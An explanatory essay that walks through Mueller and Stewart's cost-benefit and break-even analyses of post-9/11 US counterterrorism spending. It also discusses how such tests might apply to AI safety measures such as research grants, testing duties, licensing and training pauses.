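# Cost-Benefit Tests of Counterterrorism Spending and Their Application to AI Safety Measures

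## The question and the ideas it rests on

A proportionality test compares what a protective measure costs with the expected harm it averts. American regulators have long run such tests on nuclear plants, air pollution and aviation. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the risk analyst Howard Kunreuther (2002) raised the issue for terrorism in *Risk Analysis and Risk Management in an Uncertain World*, asking how much people should be willing to pay "for a small reduction in probabilities that are already extremely low". Mueller and Stewart (2011) made this the central question of *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*. They applied it to the extra $75 billion a year that American governments were spending on domestic security by 2009, and concluded that the added safety was worth far less than the money spent.

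AI now raises the same kind of question. An AI safety measure is any spending, company practice or law meant to reduce serious harm from AI, and every such measure takes money, or at least time. Someone who accepts Mueller and Stewart's conclusion about homeland security may suspect that it also applies to AI safety. This is hard to judge, because each quantity in the test is harder to estimate when the harm is a catastrophe that has never happened.

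John Mueller is a political scientist at Ohio State University and a senior fellow at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Mark Stewart is a civil engineer at the University of Newcastle in Australia who has spent decades calculating how likely structures are to fail, including buildings under explosive blasts. The method they applied to terrorism is largely an engineering one.

### Why "are we safer?" was the wrong question

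Mueller and Stewart asked whether the safety gained from counterterrorism spending after 9/11 was worth the money. Americans kept asking whether the country had become safer, which Mueller and Stewart thought was the wrong question because the answer is always yes. Even one guard at the door of one building adds a little safety.

Mueller had already examined the phrase in *Some Reflections on What, if Anything, “Are We Safer?” Might Mean* (2006), an essay for the online magazine Cato Unbound. It could mean at least six things, and the answers conflict. For instance, more people abroad hated the United States than before 2001, but fewer of them saw any point in striking it. If the question is about one person's chance of dying, the risk is tiny. Mueller estimated that even with another 9/11 every three months for five years, an individual American would have a 0.02 percent chance of dying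 in one of the attacks. The title of a later Cato Institute panel with both men, *How Safe Are We?*, is a better starting question, because more spending can add little safety in a country that is already very safe.

Clark Kent Ervin of the Aspen Institute replied to Mueller in the same issue of Cato Unbound. He objected to comparing murder with accidents, and argued that under uncertainty it is better to side with those who believe in the threat, because being wrong would then do much less harm. A proportionality test can address the first objection by giving deaths from terrorism extra weight. The argument from uncertainty is harder to address, and people who favor strict AI rules often reason the same way. That argument holds only if overreacting costs little, and Mueller and Stewart argue that the reaction to 9/11, including two wars, cost more than the attacks.

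### Expected loss

Expected loss is the probability of a harmful event multiplied by the loss if it happens. If a town has a one-in-a-hundred chance each year of a flood that would do $1 billion of damage, its expected loss is $10 million a year. This is an average over many years, or over many such towns, because in any one year the flood either does $1 billion of damage or doesn't happen.

Insurers depend on this arithmetic, and it can also be used in reverse to estimate the chance of an attack from a premium. Mueller and Stewart report that in 2009 the median premium for terrorism insurance on a $303 million property was $9,541 a year. Dividing the premium by the property's value gives a yearly chance of a destructive attack below one in 30,000. That estimate may be a little low because a federal program carried part of the insurers' risk.

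The Department of Homeland Security sometimes added the components of risk instead of multiplying them. It scored a potential target on an 80-point scale for vulnerability and consequences, scored the likelihood of attack on a 20-point scale, and summed the two. A target that nobody would ever attack could then score 80 out of 100 and qualify for protection, whereas multiplication would have given it zero. The same mistake is easy to make with AI, where the worst imaginable loss is so large that it would top any list on which likelihood counted for only a fifth of the score.

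Some analysts think cost-benefit analysis fails when a very large loss has a very small probability. Mueller and Stewart answer that the problem is how people use the result, not the method itself. Their answer seems right for a bomb in a city but less convincing for extinction, where a small error in the probability changes the expected loss by more than any government's budget.

### The value of a statistical life

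Agencies compare deaths with dollars by using the value of a statistical life, which is the money value they put on preventing one death, based on what people pay to avoid small risks of dying. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Mortality Risk Valuation* gives an example. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100, on average, to lower their own chance of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life in that group is $10 million. This is not the amount anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death. Economists estimate the real figure from surveys, wages in dangerous jobs, and purchases of products such as smoke detectors.

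The value of a statistical life rises with prices and incomes. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates each year, gives $9.1 million for 2012 and $14.2 million for 2025. Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, used a common figure of $6 million to $7 million. They mention a study for the Department of Homeland Security that recommended doubling the value for deaths from terrorism, but preferred to keep the ordinary value and count fear and economic disruption separately.

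In *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution*, Lisa Robinson, a benefit-cost specialist at Harvard, describes a cost-benefit test based on good evidence. The EPA expected one rule on fine particles to prevent 2,000 or more deaths in 2032, with costs of about $590 million and benefits of over $22 billion that year. In January 2026, however, the agency stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone, saying the estimates were too uncertain. Robinson objects that an omitted benefit looks like a benefit of zero. Anyone who tests an AI safety measure faces the same choice between reporting an uncertain estimate and omitting the benefit, but with much worse data.

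### Threat inflation

Mueller and Stewart also thought the spending resulted from threat inflation, in which officials present a danger as greater than the evidence supports. Thrall and Cramer, who edited a book of essays on the subject, define it as an effort by elites to create more concern than "disinterested analysis would justify."

Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, proposed four signs that distinguish threat inflation from ordinary caution: claims beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible, worst-case readings of many unrelated facts at once, a lower standard of proof for alarming evidence than for reassuring evidence, and circular reasoning. He found all four in the Bush administration's case for invading Iraq. Officials reasoned circularly, for example, when they cited Saddam Hussein's hostile intentions as evidence that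 he had weapons of mass destruction, and the weapons as evidence of his intentions.

People can exaggerate a threat without lying. The journalist James Fallows, whom Mueller and Stewart quote, observed that a politician who backs extravagant security can never be proved wrong. If no attack comes, the politician can say the measures worked, and if one does, that the country needed more of them. A 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper on the politics of China and climate change distinguishes deliberately inflating a threat from emphasizing one that the speaker believes in.

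Some of Kaufmann's signs are harder to apply to AI than others. Circular reasoning is as easy to spot in arguments about AI as anywhere else. But the sign that relies on disinterested experts works only if those experts roughly agree, and on AI they do not. Many AI researchers take the risk of extinction seriously, while Milton Mueller, a technology policy scholar at Georgia Tech (not the John Mueller who writes about terrorism), thinks computer scientists are poor judges of how a technology will affect society. Incentives are also mixed, since alarm helps safety organizations raise money, while companies selling models benefit when customers and regulators stay calm.

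### Measures and harms, from small to large

AI safety measures differ enormously in cost, so a single verdict on all of them would mean little. Most proposals fall into four kinds, ranging from cheap to expensive.

| Measure | What it involves | Where most of the cost falls |
|---|---|---|
| Research grants | Funders pay people to study how to make AI systems safe | The funders' budgets |
| Testing and disclosure duties | Developers must check models for dangerous abilities and report what they find | Staff, computing power and short delays |
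| Licensing | Developers need official permission to train or release the strongest models | Longer delays, a regulator, and firms that never enter the market |
| Pauses in training | Developers stop building stronger models for a time | Whatever the postponed models would have produced |

Little has been spent on the least expensive AI safety measures. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites an estimate of about $50 million for worldwide spending on catastrophic AI risk in 2020, and puts safety research at close to zero percent of world output. For the most expensive measures, little of the cost appears in a budget. Most of it is opportunity cost, the benefit given up when money or time goes to one use instead of another, which can include lives. One study that Mueller and Stewart cite estimated that slow airport security led enough short-haul travelers to drive instead of fly to cause 500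 or more extra road deaths a year. Similarly, some of the economic models surveyed in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) weigh the safety gained by waiting to deploy an AI system against the hazards of waiting.

The harms also need a scale. Its lowest level is damage comparable to that of past accidents and attacks. An AI-assisted break-in that shuts down a hospital network would belong here. Mueller and Stewart's estimates for terrorism give a sense of the range, from about $100 million for the 2009 shootings at Fort Hood in Texas, which killed 13 people, to about $200 billion for 9/11.

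A mass-casualty event would kill between tens of thousands and many millions of people but leave most of humanity alive and able to rebuild. An engineered pandemic is the usual example. At $14.2 million per statistical life, 100,000 deaths come to $1.42 trillion, excluding damage to property or trade. Societies recover from losses of this kind. When the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff suggested in 2003 that terrorists could "do away with our way of life" by killing 10,000 Americans, Mueller pointed out that Iran had survived two earthquakes that each killed some 35,000 people.

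Writers on AI often discuss existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. American officials once applied the word "existential" to terrorism, and Mueller and Stewart ridiculed them for it. People who apply it to AI mean it literally. In May 2023 hundreds of leading figures in the field signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Today's AI Threat*, an article from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, calls the nuclear comparison misleadingly simple and warns that it invites the all-or-nothing thinking of the arms race.

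It is useful to consider each harm separately, because a measure that reduces one may do little about another. Mueller and Stewart made this point about nuclear terrorism, arguing that people who fear it should spend on preventing it rather than on general protection against every kind of attack. Likewise, someone who finds extinction far-fetched can still want tests for whether a model helps people make biological weapons. Fear of extinction also does not by itself justify a rule that affects only fraud.

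### A danger with a record and a danger without one

Public alarm about AI makes the question timely in late 2026. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, 73 percent of Americans were concerned about a potential AI threat to human survival, and 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in each. In the Pew survey, 52 percent were more concerned than excited about AI, and 9 percent were more excited than concerned. These polls don't show that the danger is large. Americans also worried about terrorism, and Mueller and Stewart argued that the worry exceeded the risk. Legal scholars disagree about whether to regulate AI now for existential risks. John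 McGinnis sees an "overwhelming case" against it because he thinks rules would hold back extraordinary benefits. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) defends precaution against that view.

Mueller and Stewart had one great advantage over anyone who wants to settle this dispute by their method, because terrorism has a long record, mostly of small losses. Most attacks kill nobody. State Department figures over several decades average 482 deaths a year worldwide from international terrorism, and in the twelve years after 9/11 Islamist terrorists killed 19 people inside the United States. From data like these, Mueller and Stewart put an American's yearly chance of being killed by a terrorist at about one in 3.5 million. They then challenged anyone who expected much worse to explain why terrorists would suddenly become so much more capable. Experts had predicted such a change before. In 1996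 the historian Walter Laqueur wrote that some terrorist groups would "almost certainly" use weapons of mass destruction in the foreseeable future, and fifteen years later Mueller and Stewart considered that prediction still unfulfilled.

There is no record of AI catastrophes, and there could never be one of extinction because no one would survive to keep it. Suppose an AI disaster that would cost $1.42 trillion has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year. The expected loss is $1.42 billion a year, the same as from ten terrorist attacks a year at $142 million each. A few years of counting attacks would show whether ten a year was about right, but several decades without an AI disaster would not show whether its annual chance was one in a thousand or one in a million.

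A skeptic can still ask, as Mueller and Stewart do, why the future should differ so sharply from the past. That question has a better answer for AI than it had for terrorism. Terrorists showed little sign of growing more destructive after 2001, whereas AI companies are deliberately making their systems more capable and spending heavily to do it. This doesn't tell us how probable serious harm is, but it makes little past harm weaker evidence that the future will be safe.

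## How Mueller and Stewart tested counterterrorism spending

The record of past attacks told Mueller and Stewart roughly how often terrorists strike and how much damage they do. To judge a security budget they also had to say how much of that damage the budget prevents. Mueller and Stewart combined the three numbers in one formula:

Benefit = (probability of a successful attack) × (losses from a successful attack) × (risk reduction)

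The product of the first two terms is the expected loss. Risk reduction is the fraction of the expected loss that a measure removes, so a measure that removes 45 percent of it has a risk reduction of 0.45. A measure passes if its benefit is larger than its cost.

Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Responsible Counterterrorism Policy*, explain the formula with a dangerous curve in a road. Warning signs lower the probability of a crash, while a crash barrier lowers the damage. To add invented numbers to their example, suppose drivers crash once every two years and each crash costs $4 million, so the expected loss is $2 million a year. Signs that prevent a quarter of the crashes are worth $500,000 a year, so they easily pass if they cost $20,000 a year. Rebuilding the road fails if it costs $3 million a year, even though it might prevent three quarters of the crashes, because that benefit is worth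 only $1.5 million a year.

### Working backward from the cost

The probability in the formula is the chance of a successful attack if the measure did not exist, which nobody can observe once it does. Mueller and Stewart got around this with break-even analysis, which means working backward from a measure's cost to the probability or number of events at which it would begin to pay for itself. If the benefit has to equal the cost, then:

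Break-even number of attacks per year = cost ÷ (loss per attack × risk reduction)

In 2011 Mueller and Stewart applied this test to the $75 billion a year that American governments had added to domestic security since 9/11. They assumed that each attack would cost $100 million and that the new spending removed 45 percent of the risk, so it would save $45 million for every attack that terrorists would otherwise carry out. To break even, the spending would have to face 1,667 such attacks a year ($75 billion divided by $45 million), or more than four a day.

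For the new spending to break even, terrorists would have to succeed 1,667 times a year in a country with no security measures at all, and the spending would have to stop 45 percent of those attacks, which is 750 a year, or about two a day. At $100 million each, 750 attacks would do $75 billion of damage, equal to the cost of the spending. The 1,667 figure is easy to misread, and the 2014 paper explains it more clearly than the 2011 article, which describes the new spending as protecting against all 1,667 attacks.

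Mueller and Stewart credited older security measures and a more watchful public with removing another 50 percent of the risk, which leaves 5 percent. They did not point out that if 1,667 attacks a year were really on the way and security worked by stopping them, about 83 would still succeed. Americans would have noticed 83 attacks a year on the scale of the Fort Hood shootings, so a defender of the spending has to believe that security stopped nearly all attacks, not just 95 percent.

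Some defenders did believe something like this, and Mueller and Stewart looked for the missing attacks. They counted 54 cases in the twelve years after 9/11 in which Islamist terrorists planned or carried out violence inside the United States. Some were small, such as a plot to set off a grenade in a mall trash bin. Officials hinted that they had foiled many other plots they could not disclose. Dana Priest of the *Washington Post* asked for examples, even in general terms, and received none.

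Tighter security may also have deterred would-be terrorists. Mueller and Stewart replied that there were few plots even in the first months after 9/11, before most of the new measures were in place, and that a determined attacker who found one target guarded could pick another. These replies make it very hard to believe that security deterred hundreds of attacks a year. They are a much weaker answer to the concern that a single enormous attack could still come.

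### From car bombs to a nuclear bomb

Mueller and Stewart repeated the calculation for attacks of different sizes. The table applies their formula to the $75 billion using the risk reduction they assumed in 2011 and the slightly higher one they assumed in 2014.

| Loss per attack | Example | Break-even rate at 45% risk reduction (2011) | Break-even rate at 50% risk reduction (2014) |
|---|---|---|---|
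| $100 million | Fort Hood shootings | 1,667 a year | 1,500 a year |
| $500 million | Boston Marathon bombing | 333 a year | 300 a year |
| $5 billion | 2005 London bombings | 33 a year | 30 a year |
| $200 billion | 9/11 | about 5 every 6 years | 3 every 4 years |
| $1 trillion | Nuclear bomb at a port | 1 every 6 years | 1 every 7 years |
| $5 trillion | Nuclear bomb at Grand Central | 1 every 30 years | 1 every 33 years |

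The main result of the 2014 article was that, for the new spending to break even, there would have to be 300 attacks a year like the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, and the spending would have to stop 150 of them. The 300 is far lower than 1,667 mostly because the article assumed a more costly attack. In 2011 Mueller and Stewart had put the cost of an attack like the failed Times Square car bombing at $100 million. After Boston they raised it to $500 million. The Boston bombers killed three people and were on the loose for nearly four days, during which visitors canceled trips and businesses closed in a city that produces close to $1 billion a day. Making each attack five times as costly cuts the break-even number from 1,667 to 333.

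The rest of the difference arises because in 2014 Mueller and Stewart credited the new spending with a 50 percent reduction in risk instead of 45, and the older measures and public vigilance with 45 percent instead of 50. This lowers the figure from 333 to 300. Neither change affects how much damage the spending has to prevent, which is $75 billion a year.

Even fairly large attacks would not justify the spending. If terrorists would otherwise have repeated the London bombings in an American city every year, each dollar of the new spending would have produced three cents of benefit. Attacks as bad as 9/11 would justify the spending only if they would otherwise happen almost every year, and only one has ever occurred.

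A nuclear bomb at Grand Central Terminal on a busy day might cost $5 trillion, and 45 percent of that is $2.25 trillion, or thirty times the yearly spending. The spending would therefore break even if such an attack would otherwise happen once in 30 years. In the 2011 table, the spending leaves the country $53 billion a year worse off if the yearly chance of an attack is 1 percent, and $38 billion better off if it is 5 percent. There is no record of nuclear terrorism from which to estimate which of these chances is closer to the truth.

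Experts have disagreed by much more than that. In 2004 the political scientist Graham Allison judged that a nuclear terrorist attack on America within ten years was more likely than not if the country stayed on its current path. If the risk is the same every year, that means a yearly chance of about 7 percent or more, and at 7 percent the $75 billion would have been worth about twice its cost. Mueller had studied the steps a terrorist group would need to complete and concluded that the likelihood was vanishingly small. The ten years passed without an attack, which counts somewhat against Allison's estimate, but even with a 50 percent chance of an attack, there would be none half the time.

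Mueller and Stewart again recommend spending specifically on preventing nuclear terrorism, for instance on international agreements to track nuclear material and on sting operations against people who try to sell it.

The nuclear column assumes the same 45 percent reduction in risk as for car bombs and shootings, but airport screeners and concrete barriers do little to stop an atomic bomb. If the $75 billion reduced the nuclear risk by only 1 percent, the spending would break even at three nuclear attacks every two years.

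This answer works as an argument against general security spending, but it does not settle how large the nuclear danger is. If the yearly chance of a nuclear attack is 1 percent, the expected loss is $50 billion a year, so a program that removed a tenth of that loss could cost up to $5 billion a year and still pass the cost-benefit test. The nuclear column is also the closest match to AI, because much of the dispute about AI concerns a rare and enormous harm.

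### Favoring the spending in every assumption

Mueller and Stewart could not know most of their numbers exactly, so they tried to choose ones that favored the spending. If the spending still failed the cost-benefit test, more accurate numbers would only make it fail by a wider margin.

Mueller and Stewart put the cost at $75 billion a year, leaving out about $10 billion of private spending, wider costs such as airport delays, and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, which cost $150 billion in 2009 alone. They credited the new spending with removing 45 percent of the risk, although Michael Sheehan, a former deputy commissioner of the New York police, thought the big budget increases had added little to security. They assumed a small attack would do $100 million of damage, although most successful attacks outside war zones did tens of millions. They also used a fairly high estimate of the losses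 from 9/11, and doubted that a second such attack would shock the economy as badly as the first.

Two of their choices did not favor the spending. One was to value deaths from terrorism at the ordinary rate instead of doubling it. At Fort Hood, where deaths made up most of the loss, doubling the rate would raise the loss from $100 million to roughly $185 million and cut the break-even number from 1,667 to about 900 a year, which is still far too many to be believable.

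The other was to consider one size of attack at a time, although a real country faces a mixture of sizes. Suppose that without any security America would suffer ten Boston-size attacks and one London-size attack every year, and another 9/11 every ten years. These rates are invented and high. The expected loss would be $30 billion a year, and preventing 45 percent of it would save $13.5 billion, or 18 cents for each dollar spent. For the savings to match the spending, the mixture would also have to include a nuclear bomb about every 37 years.

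So the conclusion holds for ordinary terrorism. But the approach works only if analysts know what counts as a generous assumption. For terrorism they do, because risk reduction can't exceed 100 percent and we know roughly how bad past attacks have been. The loss from human extinction has no obvious upper limit, so an analyst who made every assumption generously could justify almost any measure.

### Cost per life saved

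Before they settled on this formula, Mueller and Stewart used a simpler test that counts only deaths. It divides a measure's cost by the number of deaths the measure is expected to prevent, which gives the cost per life saved. Their *Assessing the Costs and Benefits of United States Homeland Security Spending* applied the test only to the increase in federal spending by 2007, which was $32.1 billion a year after inflation, using three estimates of the lives it saved.

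| Estimate | What it assumes | Lives saved per year | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | The spending halves the long-run death rate from terrorism | 52 | $617.3 million |
| Conservative | The spending ends deaths from terrorism | 104 | $308.7 million |
| Upper bound | The spending stops one attack like 9/11 every six years | 500 | $64.2 million |

The long-run death rate came from a database that recorded 3,338 deaths from terrorism in the United States between 1970 and 2001, including those on 9/11. To check the upper bound, Stewart and Mueller listed nine plots that American authorities said they had foiled and guessed how many people each would have killed. The total was 1,500 deaths over six years, or 250 a year. The 1,500 included 200 for the shoe bomber, whom passengers and flight attendants had stopped.

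American regulators typically aim to spend no more than $1 million to $10 million per life saved. Even the upper-bound estimate gives a cost per life saved more than six times the top of that range. The economist Robert Hahn had found a similarly high cost for the airport security measures that followed the 1996 crash of TWA Flight 800, which was probably not caused by terrorism. He put it at $200 million to $300 million per life saved.

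Stewart and Mueller contrast these sums with smoke alarms, which they say would save a life for $200,000. They seem to have misread their source, because the passage they quote gives $200,000 per *year* of life saved. If each person saved lived another forty years, the cost would be $8 million per life. At the upper-bound estimate, homeland security would then cost eight times as much per life saved as smoke alarms, instead of 300 times as much.

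The early paper also leaves out property damage and weapons of mass destruction. Stewart and Mueller justified omitting property damage by citing a RAND estimate that the economic benefits of security are about as large as the value of the lives saved, and another that funding security through taxes roughly doubles its true cost, so the two adjustments cancel out. Leaving out nuclear weapons matters more, since the later tables show that a nuclear attack is the one case that could reverse the result.

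A Cato Institute post applied the same test to a much larger sum, the $2.8 trillion that the federal government spent on counterterrorism in the sixteen years after 9/11. At $15 million per life, that spending would have had to save 188,740 people, or 11,796 a year. Terrorists killed 172 people on American soil from 2002 through 2017. But well over half of the money went to military operations abroad, which had aims besides preventing murders in the United States. Homeland security spending is a fairer comparison, and by the post's figures it alone would have had to save 65,233 lives, still 379 times the number of people killed.

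Some security spending does well by this measure. In *Responsible Counterterrorism Policy*, Mueller and Stewart apply it to the Los Angeles police, whose $1.3 billion budget would be justified if they saved about 185 lives a year, valued at $7 million each. The city had about 300 homicides a year and a similar number of traffic deaths, and both numbers would plausibly be much higher without police. Government also overspends in areas other than counterterrorism. The paper puts the cost per life saved at $140,000 for seat belts and air bags, $187 million for a ban on asbestos, and more than $155 billion for a limit on two weedkillers in drinking water.

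Mueller and Stewart's main concern is the opportunity cost. They cite a group of experts assembled by the Danish writer Bjørn Lomborg, who estimated that spending $2 billion on vaccinating and feeding poor children could save more than 1.5 million lives, at about $1,300 per life. The economists in the same project who studied international terrorism found that measures against it cost 3 to 25 times what they were worth.

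### Measures that passed and measures that failed

Because a total of $75 billion can include both good and bad purchases, Mueller and Stewart tested several measures separately. Hardened cockpit doors and training flight crews to resist hijackers both passed the cost-benefit test. A locked, reinforced door is cheap, is in place on every flight, and blocks hijackers from taking control of the plane, the step that made 9/11 so destructive.

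Air marshals, the armed officers who ride on some flights, clearly failed the cost-benefit test, and full-body scanners, which cost $1.2 billion a year, were doubtful at best. In their 2014 article, Mueller and Stewart note that the two together cost nearly as much as all of the FBI's counterterrorism work but seem to reduce risk by a negligible amount compared with the alternatives. Protecting an ordinary office building would usually make sense only if an attack on it were a thousand times more likely than it is.

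The FBI's counterterrorism spending, about $3 billion a year, did better. If it removed 90 percent of the risk, it would break even by stopping about six Boston-size attacks a year or one 9/11 every 60 years. Mueller and Stewart allow that some readers will find this plausible. Their verdict on the $75 billion was much less favorable, mainly because that is 25 times the FBI's budget. A reader can therefore reasonably support the FBI's spending and oppose the rest without changing any beliefs about terrorists.

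### Five ways to neglect probability

Officials didn't do this arithmetic, even though it is simple. Mueller and Stewart blame what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls probability neglect, the habit of focusing on how bad an outcome would be and overlooking how unlikely it is. They describe five forms of it.

1. Officials focused on worst cases. They talked about a nuclear bomb in Manhattan while spending most of the money on much smaller attacks. The security writer Bruce Schneier points out that worst-case thinking can support opposite policies, since a nuclear plant might melt down, but without it the country might run out of power.
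2. They added probabilities to losses instead of multiplying them, as in the 100-point scale that could rank a target highly even if no one would ever attack it.
3. They ranked risks without measuring them. New York is likelier than Columbus, Ohio, to suffer a terrorist attack, but it is also likelier to suffer a tsunami, and nobody would build a sea wall on the strength of that comparison.
4. They exaggerated the importance of targets. Nearly half of federal homeland security spending went to protecting "critical infrastructure" and "key resources", and much of it covered places whose loss would have been a minor inconvenience.
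5. They exaggerated what terrorists could do. Around the time of 9/11, intelligence agencies estimated that as many as 5,000 al-Qaeda operatives were loose in the United States. By 2005 the FBI and other agencies had not found one true al-Qaeda cell there.

Worst-case thinking and exaggerated capabilities are the errors most likely to appear in arguments about AI. They are harder to identify there than in arguments about terrorism, because AI systems really are becoming more capable and there is no equivalent to a count of terrorist operatives for checking estimates afterward.

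The Department of Homeland Security had people who could analyze risk better than it usually did. In 2010 a committee of the National Research Council found that the department's models of natural disasters were close to the state of the art, but that most of its other risk analyses deserved "only low confidence." In *Terror, Security, and Money*, Mueller and Stewart (2011) give an example from 2008, when railroads complained that a new security rule did not account for how unlikely an attack on a rail car was. The Transportation Security Administration replied that it had not tried to quantify the rule's benefits because "risk is dynamic."

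### Break-even analysis in American regulation

An agency that can't estimate a probability can still do a break-even or "threshold" analysis, in which it works out how large a rule's benefit would have to be to cover the rule's cost. Officials and the public can then judge whether a benefit of that size is believable. The White House Office of Management and Budget recommends this method in Circular A-4, its guide to analyzing proposed regulations, for cases where an agency can't put a number on an important benefit.

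The agency could have done a break-even analysis of the railroad rule. For example, a hypothetical rule might cost $20 million a year and halve the risk of an attack that would do $1 billion of damage. It would break even if such an attack would otherwise happen once every 25 years. The agency could do this calculation even if the risk were changing, because it wouldn't have to estimate the risk. Someone would still have to judge whether one attack in 25 years is realistic, but everyone would be debating the same number.

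This guidance still stands in late 2026. The Biden administration issued a longer version of the circular in November 2023. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* records that the budget office rescinded that version in February 2025 and restored the 2003 original, which already contained the advice on break-even analysis. *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis* (2025) describes the same reversal and criticizes parts of the 2023 text as inconsistent. The White House still requires agencies to weigh costs and benefits. In *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*, Speck (2026) reports an argument by two researchers at the Tax Law Center that tax rules should be exempt.

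Circular A-4 covers regulations, so it would be relevant if a federal agency wrote a licensing rule for AI developers. It would not apply to a foundation's research grants or to a law that Congress passes. A separate document, Circular A-94, covers federal spending programs, and Mueller and Stewart cite it for the principle that government should be risk neutral. A risk-neutral official goes by the average expected outcome and doesn't spend extra to avoid the worst one. One of the main disagreements about AI is whether that is the right attitude toward a catastrophe no one could recover from.

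### What a failed test says about the threat

Mueller and Stewart believed that counterterrorism spending was out of proportion and that officials had inflated the threat. The first claim doesn't prove the second, because a measure can fail a cost-benefit test even when no one has exaggerated the threat.

A measure can fail a cost-benefit test even if the threat is as serious as officials say. Air marshals are the clearest example. 9/11 had shown that hijacking was a real danger, but marshals failed the test because they added so little protection beyond locked cockpit doors and passengers who were ready to fight back. Another measure might fail only because it costs too much.

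Mueller and Stewart's verdict on the full $75 billion is evidence about the size of the threat, because they assumed that the money worked very well. They set risk reduction at 45 percent, so ineffective measures can't explain the failure, and the expected loss must be too small to justify the spending. That loss can still be large. If terrorism would cost the country $10 billion a year without protection, it would be a serious problem, but spending $75 billion a year on it would still fail the test by a wide margin.

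A small expected loss doesn't show that anyone inflated the threat, since officials can overspend through honest error or because voters demand action. Showing inflation requires comparing what officials said with what they had reason to believe at the time. As evidence of this kind, Mueller and Stewart cite, for example, Attorney General John Ashcroft's 2004 announcement that al-Qaeda's arrangements for a major attack on the United States were 90 percent complete. No such attack came, and Mueller and Stewart note that Ashcroft left the episode out of his 2006 memoir.

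A measure can also pass the test when the warnings behind it are inaccurate. Cockpit doors, for example, are cheap enough to pass even if officials exaggerated the danger of hijacking. Similarly, a cheap AI research grant might pass even if the people asking for it overstate the risk. A pause in AI training might fail because it costs too much or because developers in other countries ignore it, even if the danger is real.

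## Estimating the probability of a harm that has never happened

Break-even analysis delays the need to estimate a probability but does not remove it. Mueller and Stewart calculated that the new security spending would have to prevent 1,667 small attacks a year to pay for itself. They still had to show that, without the spending, terrorists would have carried out far fewer. They could do this because researchers record deaths from terrorism, prosecutors describe foiled plots, and insurers sell coverage at prices that reflect some estimate of the risk.

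There is no evidence of this kind for an AI catastrophe, so people who want a probability have mostly asked experts. Even for terrorism, where the evidence is better, a question about rare, enormous attacks remained open.

### Deaths, plots and premiums

Mueller and Stewart's *Terrorism and Bathtubs* counts 3,463 deaths from terrorism in the United States from 1970 through 2016, or about 74 a year. That gives an American a yearly chance of about one in 4 million of dying in a terrorist attack. Drowning in a bathtub is more than five times as likely, at one in 725,000.

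The estimated chance of dying in a terrorist attack depends heavily on which years an analyst counts. It was one in 39 million from 2002 through 2016, and the Cato Institute's *Cato Handbook for Policymakers* (2022) puts it at about one in 80 million for the period since 9/11. In 2001 it was one in 101,000. That year accounts for 2,982 of the 3,463 deaths behind the long-run average of 74 a year. Without it, the average would be about ten. To choose between these figures, an analyst has to decide whether to expect another 9/11, and can't determine that from a count of deaths.

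Plots show what terrorists tried to do as well as what they achieved. Mueller and Stewart found 124 plots by Islamist extremists to commit terrorism in the United States between 9/11 and the end of 2017. Terrorists carried out 27 of them in some form and killed people in ten, for an average of six deaths a year. The authorities stopped the other 97. Mueller and Stewart thought most of those plotters were so inept that the toll might have risen only to 12 or perhaps 18 deaths a year if the police had left them alone.

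A list like this can miss cases. Mueller and Stewart cite an FBI estimate that only one terrorism case in four leads to terrorism charges, because prosecutors often choose a charge that is easier to prove, such as an immigration violation. But some of the people convicted on lesser charges served short sentences and were released, and none of them seems to have been involved in a later plot.

Insurance premiums seem the most objective evidence, because an insurer that underestimates a danger loses money. Mueller and Stewart asked why the Department of Homeland Security couldn't estimate the risk of terrorism if private companies would stake their own money on an estimate. They used a $9,541 premium on a $303 million property to put the annual probability of an attack at less than one in 30,000. That figure assumes every attack destroys the whole property. If a typical attack destroyed a tenth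 of it, the same premium would cover attacks ten times as often, or about one every 3,200 years. But part of the premium covers the insurer's overheads and profit instead of losses, which lowers the implied probability.

Insurers have also been badly wrong about terrorism. Kunreuther (2009), in *Commentary on Terrorism and Risk Communication*, recalls that even after terrorists bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, most American commercial policies covered terrorism without naming it, and customers paid nothing for the coverage. Anyone estimating the probability of an attack from that price would have put it at zero. After 9/11 cost insurers $35 billion, most insurers excluded terrorism from their policies until the federal government agreed to share the losses.

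Insurance prices can also change for reasons unrelated to the threat. Insurance Journal's *Buyer's Market* (2026) reports that American terrorism premiums fell by an average of 10.4 percent in the last quarter of 2025, when fourteen insurers were competing for the business. It warns that cheaper coverage doesn't necessarily mean less danger.

### Whether 9/11 was a fluke

Critics of Mueller and Stewart saw a weakness in relying on the death count. Kenneth Anderson (2017), in *The Bathtub Fallacy and Risks of Terrorism*, took up an argument by the journalist Justin Fox that terrorism has a fat-tailed distribution, in which rare, very large events account for much of the total harm. Bathtub accidents are small and unrelated, so their yearly total barely changes, whereas terrorism can stay at a low level for decades and then kill thousands of people in a morning. Fox compared it to American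 house prices, which had not fallen nationally for more than fifty years before 2006. The belief that they couldn't fall made the crash more likely and more costly.

Fox also interviewed Baruch Fischhoff, a risk researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, who said that people who look only at the average "are doing the analysis wrong." Anderson, a law professor, adds that comparing terrorism with dangers like lightning ends the discussion too early, because once lightning is judged more dangerous, nobody works out what a particular security measure would achieve.

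The blog Slate Star Codex argues that if terrorists set off one nuclear bomb a century and killed 3 million people, nuclear terrorism would kill an average of 30,000 people a year, but someone who counted deaths during the other 99 years would find none.

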